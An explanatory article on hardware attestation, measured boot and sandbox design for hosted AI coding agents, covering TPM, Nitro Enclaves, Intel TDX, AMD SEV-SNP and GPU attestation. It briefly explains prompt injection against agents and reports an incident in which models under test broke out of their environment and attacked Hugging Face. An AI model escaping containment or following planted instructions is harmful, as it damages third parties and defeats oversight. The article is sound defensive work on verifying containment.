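# Hardware attestation and environment fingerprinting for AI agent sandboxes

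## Why would anyone need proof of which sandbox an agent ran in?

Hardware attestation and environment fingerprinting are two ways to find out remotely what kind of environment a program is running in. In hardware attestation, a machine records which software it started and signs the record with a key protected by its hardware. In environment fingerprinting, an observer measures or probes the environment (its operating system, files, and the addresses it can reach) and compares the results with those from known environments. Both methods were in use in computer security long before AI agents existed.

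An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Many of those actions involve running code that no person has read, so the companies that operate agents usually confine them to a sandbox, a restricted environment for running the agent's code and tools. The people with the most at stake often do not own the sandbox and cannot inspect it.

Suppose a software firm (the customer) hires a coding agent from a company (the operator) that hosts such agents on rented cloud machines. Their agreement allows the agent to read one repository (the firm's source code and its history), run code, and connect to one outside address, a package server that provides the libraries the code needs. The customer sends a bug report and later receives a proposed fix. The fix would look the same if the agent had worked on a shared server with an open internet connection, alongside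 forty other firms' repositories.

### What happens when an agent runs code

A language model only produces text. To run the repository's tests, the coding agent's model writes a command. An ordinary program around the model extracts the command from the text, executes it in the sandbox, and adds the output to what the model reads next. If the output shows that three tests failed, the model might write an edit to a file and then a command to rerun the tests. The model itself often runs on other machines, so the sandbox may contain all of the agent's actions but no part of the model.

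*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, explains why this loop is harder to secure than an ordinary cloud service. Developers set an ordinary service's logic when they compile it, and the data it processes does not change that logic. An agent's model picks the next action from whatever text it has read, so an attacker can redirect the agent by planting an instruction in a document, without breaking any password or permission check. This attack is called prompt injection. A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including the comments and documentation of every library it downloads. Its operator cannot list in advance the commands it will issue, so the sandbox has to hold against all of them. The survey cites one evaluation of agents without such isolation, in which over 75% of adversarially crafted shell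 commands executed successfully.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and every other program must request them through system calls.

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives its own files, process list and network. Containers separate programs from one another, but the programs all share the host machine's kernel. Operators can filter the system calls a container may make, but the permitted calls still reach that kernel, which leaves the workload, in the words of gVisor's developers, "only one system call away from host compromise". Google Cloud's documentation page *GKE Sandbox* lists two kinds of user as especially exposed to container escapes: organisations that run code uploaded by their customers, and AI agents that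 generate and execute code, "often without supervision".

gVisor itself is an open-source program that puts a second kernel in between. It runs on the host as a normal application, and its central component, the Sentry, re-implements Linux's system calls in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, and the host kernel never receives the request. Some requests do need the host's help. The Sentry then makes a call of its own, from a short list of permitted ones. To get out, an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common.

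A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel, which the host starts for a single workload. The processor's virtualisation hardware isolates it from the host, and a program called a hypervisor handles the few events that cross between them. This stronger isolation adds startup time and overhead. By Google Cloud's figures, a gVisor sandbox starts in under 200 milliseconds, while a microVM takes one to two seconds and uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory before it does any work.

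A microVM is not automatically the most secure of these sandboxes. gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but its *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system more secure in itself. The host software that imitates disks and network cards for a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call, and a bug there is just as dangerous. A customer therefore learns little from an operator's claim to use microVMs, because the version and settings matter as much. The sandbox may also never have started. gVisor's developers say it cannot stop an exploit in the container-management program that makes that program launch a container without gVisor. The coding agent would still fix bugs, so its customer would see no difference.

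### Keeping the agent in and keeping the host out

These barriers protect the host, its other tenants and, to some degree, the outside world from the code in the sandbox, but they don't protect that code from the host. Whoever administers a machine can read the memory of an ordinary microVM running on it. The operator, the cloud provider, or an intruder with the privileges of either could therefore copy the customer's source code and the coding agent's access keys, or alter a test result before it reaches the model.

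A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer whose memory the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. This is the reverse of a sandbox, which protects the rest of the machine from the program inside. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, an encryption engine that scrambles data on the way into memory and unscrambles it only when a computation needs it. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its kernel and all its programs.

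*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's own documentation, adds "a potentially misbehaving host" to the usual attackers, hostile programs and network intruders. The host need not be malicious, but it runs so much software that a guest is safer not depending on it. The host still creates and destroys the confidential virtual machine, and it can starve the machine of processor time or network bandwidth, an attack that Reshetova and Bilbao leave outside their threat model. It also supplies the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up options, which they advise treating as untrusted until attestation has established what they are. Without that check, a host could load software of its own choosing into the protected memory, and the encryption would protect that software instead of the intended program.

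TEEs differ in whom they exclude. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes an Amazon cloud product that lets a customer create an isolated virtual machine from part of a rented one, with data that even the rented machine's root user can't reach. This protects the data from the customer's own administrators.

"Isolation" can mean keeping the agent in or keeping the host out, and people often don't say which they mean. Confusing the two can leave code or data exposed. A coding agent in a good microVM without a TEE has trouble getting out, but the host can watch everything it does. If the agent runs in a TEE with unrestricted network access, the host can't see what it does, but the agent can post the repository anywhere. Forough and colleagues state that a TEE will carry out a misguided agent's plan as faithfully as a sound one. One machine can provide both kinds of isolation. InfoQ's *AWS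 Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a service that gives each workload its own microVM and kernel, with an optional confidential mode that releases keys only after attestation. The two aims can also conflict, because the host's monitoring tools can't read memory that is hidden from the host.

Attestation was developed to help protect workloads from outsiders, but it is also relevant to sandboxes that contain an agent. The operator builds the sandbox around the coding agent and is usually the only party that knows what was built. A customer who doubts the operator therefore can't rely on its description of the sandbox. More reliable evidence has to come from a part of the machine that the operator cannot alter.

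### Hashes, signatures and the RFC 9334 roles

Without attestation hardware, a customer could have the agent inspect its own environment. Inside gVisor, the command that prints the kernel's log returns joke messages written by the developers, such as "Searching for needles in stacks...". These messages can serve as an environment fingerprint, a set of observed properties that distinguishes one sandbox from another. But they are easy to fake, because an operator could make an ordinary container print the same lines.

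Attestation uses two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures, to make faking harder. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always yields the same hash, changing a single character yields a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. When a machine records the hash of software or settings before or while it uses them, that record is called a measurement. A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. In remote attestation, hardware that the operator doesn't control holds the private key and signs the measurements.

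AWS defines attestation as a process that proves to any party that "only trusted software, drivers, and boot processes" are running. A hash can identify a piece of software but can't show whether it is any good, so someone still has to decide whether to trust it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most of the internet's technical standards. It provides a common vocabulary built around three roles, but doesn't prescribe a protocol.

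The attester is the machine that gives evidence about itself, in this case the one that runs the coding agent's sandbox. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and against reference values, the measurements it expects from an approved environment. The relying party receives the verifier's result and acts on it, for instance by sending the source code or refusing to. The verifier trusts an endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, to vouch that the attester's hardware can measure and sign properly. It also trusts whoever supplies the reference values. For the coding agent, that could be the operator, or the customer if the operator publishes the sandbox's source code and the customer can rebuild it.

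Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a result, which it can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is convenient when there are many relying parties, but the attester may keep the result for a while, so each relying party has to consider its age. The background-check model gives the relying party the raw evidence, which may contain sensitive details of the machine.

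One party may also play several roles. A relying party can be its own verifier, which is convenient and harmless. But if the coding agent's operator is the verifier, the customer still has to take the operator's word for the result, even though it is signed.

### Who wants the proof, and whom they distrust

The customer of a hosted agent distrusts the operator and everyone whose infrastructure the operator relies on, including the cloud provider's staff. This distrust can be reasonable even if the operator is honest, because an honest operator can still misconfigure a network rule.

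A key server, a program that stores secrets, has a simpler task. It must treat every machine that requests a secret as untrusted. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that delivers an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The coding agent's customer could encrypt the repository and release its key in the same way. Attestation is most effective when it is required before the code is released, because a sandbox with the wrong measurements never receives the code, whereas a report after the job can only reveal that the code has already gone to the wrong place.

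Evaluators, who test what a model can do or whether it behaves safely, need to prove to their readers which sandbox the agent ran in. A finding that a model failed to break into a network means little unless the model had the tools, time and network access that the evaluator describes. Readers may distrust the evaluator, or an AI company that hosted the test on its own machines.

Auditors investigating an incident distrust accounts written after it, so they need evidence recorded beforehand. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models they were. An auditor could have used signed evidence from the start of the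 test to check what containment OpenAI had put in place. That evidence would not have stopped the models from escaping or helped Hugging Face, which had no reason to connect the attack with anybody's test.

### What the coding agent's customer would want proved

The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the computation, resource limits, files, network, protection of data, control over actions, and monitoring. For coding agents on a developer's own computer, akingscote thinks that off-the-shelf products may be enough, while tests of hacking ability need a whole "sandbox ecosystem". A hosted coding agent falls somewhere between the two. Its customer would want proof of at least the following:

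1. The isolation software (gVisor, say, or a microVM with a particular kernel) really started, in a known version and with known settings.
2. The sandbox contained the agreed repository and no other firm's files.
3. The egress rules, which govern the outside addresses a sandbox may contact, allowed the package server and nothing else. This is harder than it sounds, since the equipment that enforces such rules often sits outside the sandbox.
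4. The agent's access key permitted it to read that one repository, and not to change it or open others.
5. The model, its standing instructions and its tools were the ones the customer had agreed to.
6. The packages that the agent downloaded were the expected ones. They enter the sandbox after it has started, so a measurement taken at launch does not cover them. The package server is a risk in its own right: Google Cloud warns that an attacker may break out by exploiting services that sandboxed code can reach, and that each of them needs its own protection.
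7. Neither the operator nor the cloud provider could read the source code or tamper with the results.
8. A log of the agent's actions exists, and nobody has edited it.
9. The evidence came from the machine that did this job, while it was doing it. An operator with one exemplary sandbox and a hundred careless ones could otherwise answer every customer's question from the exemplary one.

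## How does hardware sign a statement of what software was started?

A measurement is only worth signing if the software it describes could not have falsified it. The machine therefore has to measure each program before that program runs and store the result where the program cannot alter it.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code stored permanently in a chip loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage measures, or hashes, the next one before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device whose built-in firmware measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. The kernel could then measure an application the same way.

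A tampered bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but the tampering would still show in the record, because the firmware hashed the bootloader before it ran. A verifier that finds an unfamiliar bootloader in the record has no reason to believe anything recorded after it. Nothing measures the first stage, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. The first stage is therefore part of the root of trust, which is the hardware, firmware and keys that a verifier must trust in order to rely on the evidence.

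Measured boot records which software starts but does not block any of it. Secure boot checks digital signatures and blocks unsigned code. A machine with only measured boot will start a malicious kernel and record its hash accurately.

The record itself needs protection, since a malicious kernel could delete its own line from an ordinary list in memory. The hardware therefore keeps the record in a register that running software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

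new value = H(old value || hash of the item)

H is a hash function, often SHA-384, which produces 48 bytes. The symbol || joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this simplified example uses three-digit numbers. Each new register value is the last three digits of 31 × the old value + the item's hash. The coding agent's machine loads a kernel (hash 012), a file of egress rules (045) and the agent program (030). The register goes from 000 to 012, then to 417 (31 × 12 + 45), and finally to 957, the last three digits of 31 × 417 + 30 = 12,957.

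| What the machine loads | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 012, rules 045, agent 030 | 012 | 417 | 957 |
| The same, with altered rules 046 | 012 | 418 | 988 |
| Kernel 012, agent 030, rules 045 | 012 | 402 | 507 |

Each update uses the result of the previous one, so changing one item changes every value after it, and changing the order also changes the result. The order can matter for security. In the last row, the agent starts before its egress rules are in force and may briefly be able to contact anyone.

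With the toy function, an operator who had altered the rules could still make the register end on 957 by padding the agent program until its hash was 999, since 31 × 418 + 999 = 13,957. A real function must not allow this, and SHA-384 has no known weakness of this kind.

One register can summarise any number of items, but nobody can recover the items from it, so machines usually also keep a plain log of them. The verifier repeats the updates from the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. If someone has edited the log, the result will not match.

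### Launch measurements on four platforms

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that has a set of these registers, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), and signing keys that never leave it. The firmware, bootloader and kernel send hashes to the chip, which does not examine any software itself. On request, the chip signs the current register values, and the signed set is called a quote.

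Virtual machines on one host cannot safely share a TPM, so cloud providers give each one a virtual TPM, which is a software imitation. A virtual TPM typically keeps its permanent storage in a file on the host, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the large cloud providers implement confidential virtual machines. The file is often encrypted, but encryption alone does not stop the host from damaging it or restoring an older copy. One remedy is to run the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine and tie it to the processor. In the design described in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), the virtual TPM requests a signed report from the processor that contains a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. A verifier that accepts the report can then use the hash to identify the virtual TPM.

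Amazon's Nitro Enclaves use the same kind of register, but the Nitro Hypervisor keeps the values and produces the evidence. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes six measurements. The "parent" in the table is the rented virtual machine from which the customer creates the enclave.

| Register | What it measures | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave's image file | The enclave started from the approved image |
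| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and first boot files | The kernel is the approved one |
| PCR2 | The applications | The programs are the approved ones |
| PCR3 | The access role assigned to the parent | The parent has the expected role |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | The enclave belongs to one particular parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image | The expected publisher signed the image |

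The tool that builds the image prints the first three values, so a customer who can rebuild exactly the same image can calculate them without asking the operator. AWS's instructions for PCR3 use the register formula to hash 48 zero bytes (an empty register) followed by the name of the role, except that the name is not hashed first. An enclave started in debug mode produces evidence in which these registers are all zeros, so it cannot match an ordinary policy.

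Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) record the initial contents of a confidential virtual machine in one register and what loads later in four others. As the host builds the machine, it adds pages of memory one at a time. The TDX module, a protected piece of Intel software, hashes each page's address and then its contents, in blocks of 256 bytes, and puts the result in a register named MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain). The host must finalize MRTD before the machine runs. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), these first pages contain the virtual firmware, so MRTD by itself does not identify the kernel. The firmware extends the four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with its configuration, the kernel and the boot options, and software inside the machine can keep extending them while it runs.

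What each runtime register records is partly a convention. *Intel TDX Demystified* assigns the kernel, its options and its first files to RTMR1, and reserves RTMR3. Eisoldt and colleagues put the kernel in RTMR1, the options and first files in RTMR2, and events after boot in RTMR3. A verifier has to know which convention the firmware follows, or it will compare good measurements with the wrong reference values.

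TDX signs in two steps. The processor first produces a report and protects it with a checksum computed using a secret key inside the processor, so only software on the same machine can check it. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, then verifies the checksum and signs the report with a key so that anyone can check it. The report also includes some facts that no register measures, such as whether debugging was permitted, and a verifier has to check these separately.

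AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a small security processor on the same chip builds a launch digest. For each page of initial memory, it records the current digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. It then hashes that record to produce the new digest. This is the register formula with more information in each step, so the same code at a different address gives a different result. The digest also covers the CPU's initial state, which determines where execution begins. For a few pages, the digest covers only the address. One of these pages holds secret keys that differ at every launch, and hashing them would make the digest impossible to predict.

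How much an AMD digest covers depends on how the cloud provider starts the machine. If the host passes the kernel in directly, the digest can cover the firmware, the kernel, its options and its first files. This requires firmware modified to have room for a table of hashes of the last three, and the firmware checks each one against the table as it loads. Without the table, the digest typically covers only the firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues found this on Amazon's SEV-SNP machines, where they detected no change in the digest when the owner configured secure boot, even though secure boot affects which kernel may start.

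| Platform | Measured at launch | Measured later | What signs | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | The boot stages, as each reports the next | Whatever software sends to the chip | The TPM | TPM manufacturer and first boot code; often the cloud provider if the TPM is virtual |
| Nitro Enclaves | Image, kernel and applications; also parent and signer | Nothing among the six documented values | Nitro Hypervisor | Amazon |
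| Intel TDX | Virtual firmware | Configuration, kernel, boot options, applications | Quoting enclave | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual firmware, and sometimes kernel, options and first files | Nothing, unless a virtual TPM does it | AMD Secure Processor | AMD |

### Certificate chains

A verifier that checks a signature also has to know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed a certificate may have its own certificate, and the verifier follows this chain up to a root certificate it already trusts.

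The AMD Root Key, at the top of AMD's chain, certifies an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key certifies the individual chip's key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which signs the reports. The chip derives this key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the versions of its firmware. New firmware therefore produces a new signing key, and a verifier can refuse reports signed with a key from a firmware version with known flaws. A cloud provider may instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), derived from a seed that AMD keeps for that provider. This makes it easier to move workloads between machines, but the key no longer belongs to a single chip. Amazon's SEV-SNP service uses a VLEK.

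Intel issues a certificate for a key belonging to each registered platform, and that key certifies the quoting enclave's signing key. Intel also publishes lists of revoked certificates. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* says the Nitro root certificate has a lifetime of 30 years and tells verifiers to turn off revocation list checks. Verifiers must still confirm that every certificate in the chain is within its validity period.

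### Adding a GPU

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a CPU's launch measurement does not cover the GPU. A customer who wants proof that nobody could read the code while the model processed it needs evidence from both chips. The connection between them is also exposed to the host, so they have to encrypt the data they exchange.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a report containing that number and its own measurements, signed with a key that it creates at startup. A permanent key built into the device certifies the startup key. The verifier checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then reads the driver and GPU firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's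 reference values for those versions, and checks each measurement in the report against them.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the two chips belong to the same system, because an operator could send a report from a well-configured CPU with one from a GPU in another rack. In EnclaveX, a measured component of the kernel has the driver attest the GPU, then submits both reports to a service that holds the user's secrets. The setup in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also checks a TDX quote together with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases the session keys for its confidential mode only after the whole chain has passed.

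Another method uses a field in the CPU's evidence that is reserved for data chosen by the attested software. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report in this field of the Intel quote, so that one signature binds the two. The field holds only 64 bytes, so for anything larger, software usually inserts a hash and sends the full document alongside. The link is only as reliable as the software that filled the field, so the verifier must first recognise that software from the CPU's measurements. The GPU's measurements identify only its firmware and driver, so software in the virtual machine has to measure the model.

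### A complete exchange

Suppose the coding agent's sandbox is a TDX virtual machine and the customer runs its own verifier. The exchange could go as follows.

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable number, a nonce, and sends it to the sandbox.
2. A program in the sandbox creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and requests a report with this hash in the 64-byte data field.
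3. The TDX module adds the values of MRTD and the runtime registers, and the processor adds the version numbers of its own security components.
4. The quoting enclave confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it. The sandbox sends the resulting quote to the verifier, along with the public key.
5. The verifier obtains the platform's certificate from Intel or from a local cache, follows the chain to Intel's root, and checks that no certificate in it has been revoked.
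6. It hashes its own copy of the nonce with the public key it received and compares the result with the data field.
7. It compares the measurements with its reference values, and checks that debugging was off and the security components are up to date.
8. If everything passes, the customer's systems open a connection using that public key and send the repository. Otherwise they send nothing.

The data field in step 2 has no fixed meaning. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) models the equivalent AMD field as an arbitrary value that the firmware does not interpret. The signature shows that software in the measured machine supplied these bytes, but the two sides must agree beforehand on what the bytes stand for. A nonce shows that the evidence is new, and the hash of a public key shows where the encrypted connection ends, which helps against relay attacks.

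Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows the machine signed the evidence after the nonce existed, but the measurements may be much older. If the sandbox started on Monday and signs a quote on Friday, the quote is fresh, but its MRTD still describes Monday's launch. Some services do not allow a nonce in the hardware report. On the Microsoft Azure machines that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, Microsoft's software requested the AMD report while the machine was loading and stored it in a virtual TPM, so a customer who asked later received the stored copy.

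For each value compared in step 7, the policy can require an exact match, set a range, or accept any entry on a list. For example, the customer might require one specific firmware hash, a minimum version for the processor's security components, and either of two kernel hashes while the operator rolls out an update.

Nitro evidence has the same basic parts in a different format. The document contains the register values, a timestamp, the signing certificate and the rest of its chain, plus optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data, each of up to 1,024 bytes. AWS's validation steps are to decode the document, extract its contents, verify the certificate chain and check the signature. A document from any genuine Nitro enclave would pass these steps, even if the enclave was built to steal the repository. Detecting such an enclave requires comparing the register values with reference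 values.

### Releasing a key only to an attested machine

In the exchange above, the customer runs a verifier and decides when to send the code. The customer can also leave that decision to a key server such as the AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and can check Nitro evidence before using them.

The customer first creates a key in KMS and uses it to generate a data key, which KMS returns in two copies, one readable and one encrypted. The customer encrypts the repository with the readable copy and then destroys that copy. It can now upload the encrypted repository and the encrypted data key to storage that the operator can reach, because neither is of any use until KMS decrypts the data key. The rule for doing so might read:

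```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-host"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "9c41...e07b"
    }
  }
}
```

The rule lets the operator's role, `agent-host`, request decryption only with evidence from an enclave whose image has the stated hash (shortened here). Inside the enclave, the agent's software creates a key pair, obtains an attestation document that includes the public key, and attaches the document to its request. KMS verifies that the document came from a genuine enclave and compares the document's image hash with the one in the policy. According to AWS, if one of the operator's administrators uses the same role to send a request without a document, the condition cannot be satisfied and KMS denies the request.

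AWS states that KMS encrypts the data key it returns with the public key from the attestation document, so that only the matching private key in the enclave can decrypt it. This is necessary because a Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own, and its messages pass through the parent machine, which the operator administers. If KMS returned the data key unencrypted, the operator could read it in transit, even though the enclave had passed the attestation check.

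The same encryption makes a stolen attestation document much less useful, because an operator who resubmitted an old one would get a response that only the original enclave could decrypt. This may be why KMS can work without a nonce. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which covers a related Amazon product, describes the nonce as a defence against reused documents but says that attestation with KMS does not use it.

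The condition protects the key only if no other rule allows decryption without it and the operator cannot edit the policy, so the customer should keep the key in its own account. Every new version of the image has a new hash, so even a harmless update locks the agent out until somebody changes the policy. AWS suggests checking the signing certificate (PCR8) and the parent's role (PCR3) for more flexibility. The policy then keeps working after updates, but the customer has to trust whoever signs the images to sign only good ones.

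Attested key release can also protect software that the launch measurement does not cover. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes a virtual machine whose main disk is encrypted. A small program among the measured boot files sends a quote to a server that the customer controls, and receives the disk's key if the measurements match. Schambach and colleagues warn that releasing keys to a whole virtual machine may not keep secrets from an administrator of Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run containers across many computers. Such an administrator may be able to open a command line inside the confidential machine and read what is there. EnclaveX therefore measures the individual application too, releases secrets only to that application, and disables the kernel features that would let an administrator copy its memory.

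### What a valid signature establishes

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the relying party's task to three checks: the signature leads back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. If the coding agent's evidence passes, the customer knows that a key certified by the manufacturer signed the measurements after the customer chose the nonce, and that the measurements match software the customer had approved. If the data field contains the hash of a connection key, the customer also knows that software in the measured machine put the hash there.

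The customer still has to judge whether that software is safe, because a measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. The launch measurement also doesn't cover packages that the agent downloads later.

The conclusion depends on several parties being honest and competent. The customer must trust the chipmaker to build the processor without a backdoor, protect its root keys and write firmware that attackers cannot exploit. The customer must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd in the cloud, where the same company usually owns the building and administers the host software, so the customer trusts it in the first role and distrusts it in the second. The customer must also trust the developers of the measured software and, as before, whoever supplies the reference values and runs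 the verifier.

Cloud providers often belong on the list also because they control critical parts of the software inside the protected machine, as Eisoldt and colleagues found for all the major providers. Microsoft's SEV-SNP machines depended on closed-source firmware, so customers could see its hash but could not rebuild the firmware to check what code the hash represented. Amazon processed customers' images with a closed-source tool before launch. These findings date from early 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its firmware.

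The researchers left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. Amazon also runs the key service in the example above. This matters little to a customer who trusts Amazon and doubts only the agent's operator, but a customer who wants protection from Amazon itself would be relying on Amazon's own signature.

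## What must be measured to identify an agent's sandbox?

Two sandboxes can have identical launch measurements but different contents. An operator typically builds one virtual machine image, starts a fresh copy for each job, and adds the customer's repository, access keys and network rules once the copy is running. The coding agent's sandbox would then have the same launch measurement as every other sandbox started from that image, including one with an open internet connection.

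Late-loaded content is any prompt, code, data or setting that enters a sandbox after its launch measurement. It matters a great deal for an agent because agents take their instructions from text. With the same kernel and program, an agent might make a careful repair under one system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each job) and a reckless one under another.

### Which parts a launch measurement covers

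The table applies to a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine that downloads a container after it starts.

| Part | In the coding agent's sandbox | Covered by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The virtual firmware | Yes |
| Kernel | Linux and its start-up options | On TDX, in the runtime registers; on SEV-SNP, it depends on the provider |
| File system | The operating system's programs and libraries | Only the first boot files, if those |
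| Container image | The agent program and the test software | No |
| Sandbox policy | gVisor's settings, and the requests the host may make | No |
| Mounted data | The customer's repository | No |
| Credentials | The key for reading the repository | No |
| Egress rules | Package server only | No |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, test runner | Only if a measured image contains them |
| Model version | The model that chooses the commands | No, and it often runs elsewhere |
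| System prompt | The operator's instructions to the model | No |

This division depends on both the chip and how the operator packages the sandbox. A Nitro Enclave's image contains its applications, so an operator could build the tools and system prompt into the image, where the launch measurements would cover both. Every edit to the prompt would then require a new image with new hashes.

If an agent remembers earlier jobs, its memory must also be measured, because notes from those jobs can affect later work. Forough and colleagues sketch a single agent whose credentials, local memory and checks on tool calls are all inside one attested machine. Even in that design, the databases the agent searches, its external storage and the services behind its tools are outside the protected boundary or only partly within it.

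### Identifying files by their contents

Operators can refer to a container image by a tag or by a digest. A tag, such as `agent-sandbox:stable`, is a label that the publisher can move to a different image. A digest is a hash that depends on everything in the image. If the evidence covers a settings file that names only the tag, the publisher can move the tag without changing the file or its hash. The evidence then still matches, although the sandbox runs different software. A Git branch, unlike a specific commit (a saved version of a repository), has the same weakness, as does a model name ending in "latest".

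The machine checks an image's digest when it downloads the image. A Linux feature called dm-verity can protect files for as long as the machine runs. It divides a disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and stores a hash of each one. It then packs these hashes into blocks of their own, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With 32-byte hashes, 128 fit into a block. A 4 GiB disk has 1,048,576 data blocks, whose hashes fill 8,192 blocks. The hashes of those fill 64 blocks, and the hashes of those 64 fit into one block, whose hash is the root.

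When a program reads a data block, dm-verity has the kernel check it against the stored hashes up to the root. To avoid detection, an attacker who changes one file would have to change a hash at every level, including the root. If the operator puts the root hash in the kernel's start-up options and the platform measures those options, the evidence covers the whole disk, and the machine doesn't have to read all 4 GiB before it starts. The disk must be read-only, so a coding agent's working directory, where it edits files, must be on a separate disk that dm-verity does not cover.

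Software inside the machine can also record late-loaded content in a runtime register by extending the register with each item's hash before using the item. This works only if the program that loads the content is measured and the agent can't bypass it. A quote signed before the extension won't include the new item, so a customer who requested evidence at the start of a job should request it again at the end.

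Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures files automatically. Following the administrator's policy, the kernel hashes a file when a program opens or executes it, adds the hash to a log, and extends a register, normally one in a TPM. Programs start in a slightly different order each time, so the final register value varies even between healthy machines. A verifier therefore has to check each entry in the log.

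IMA is poorly suited to some of what a coding agent does. If the policy covers only files that the kernel executes directly, running a Python script produces a hash of the Python interpreter but not of the script, which the interpreter only reads. A command typed straight into the interpreter is not a file, so IMA does not hash it. A broader policy would record the scripts, but the agent has only just written them, so no one has reference values for them. Investigators could use such a log afterwards to establish which files ran, but the customer could not use it to approve them in advance.

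### Attaching settings to the evidence

Settings can undo the protection of a measured image. Programs receive some settings as environment variables, which are named values that the host passes in at startup. One such variable can redirect package downloads to another server. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines, warned in the notes to an early release that it did not measure environment variables and that a malicious host might be able to attach a shared file system to the protected machine.

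The project's later approach puts the settings in a document and binds the document's hash to the hardware evidence. It does this because the virtual machine images are generic while each workload needs its own policy, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The host supplies the hash at launch, and the processor includes it in the signed evidence, in a field called HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID on TDX. This field is separate from the 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine fills at runtime.

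The processor doesn't check that the hash matches the policy, so a program in the measured image has to. According to Edgeless Systems, whose product Contrast uses this method, a small program finds the policy on a special disk early in startup, hashes it, and compares the result with the value in the attestation report. If the two differ, startup stops. Otherwise, the program saves the policy where the machine's management software will read it.

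If a dishonest host loosens the egress rules in the document but supplies the original hash, the machine does not start. If the host supplies a new hash that matches the altered document, the machine starts, but the new hash appears in the evidence, and a verifier that expects the original hash rejects that evidence.

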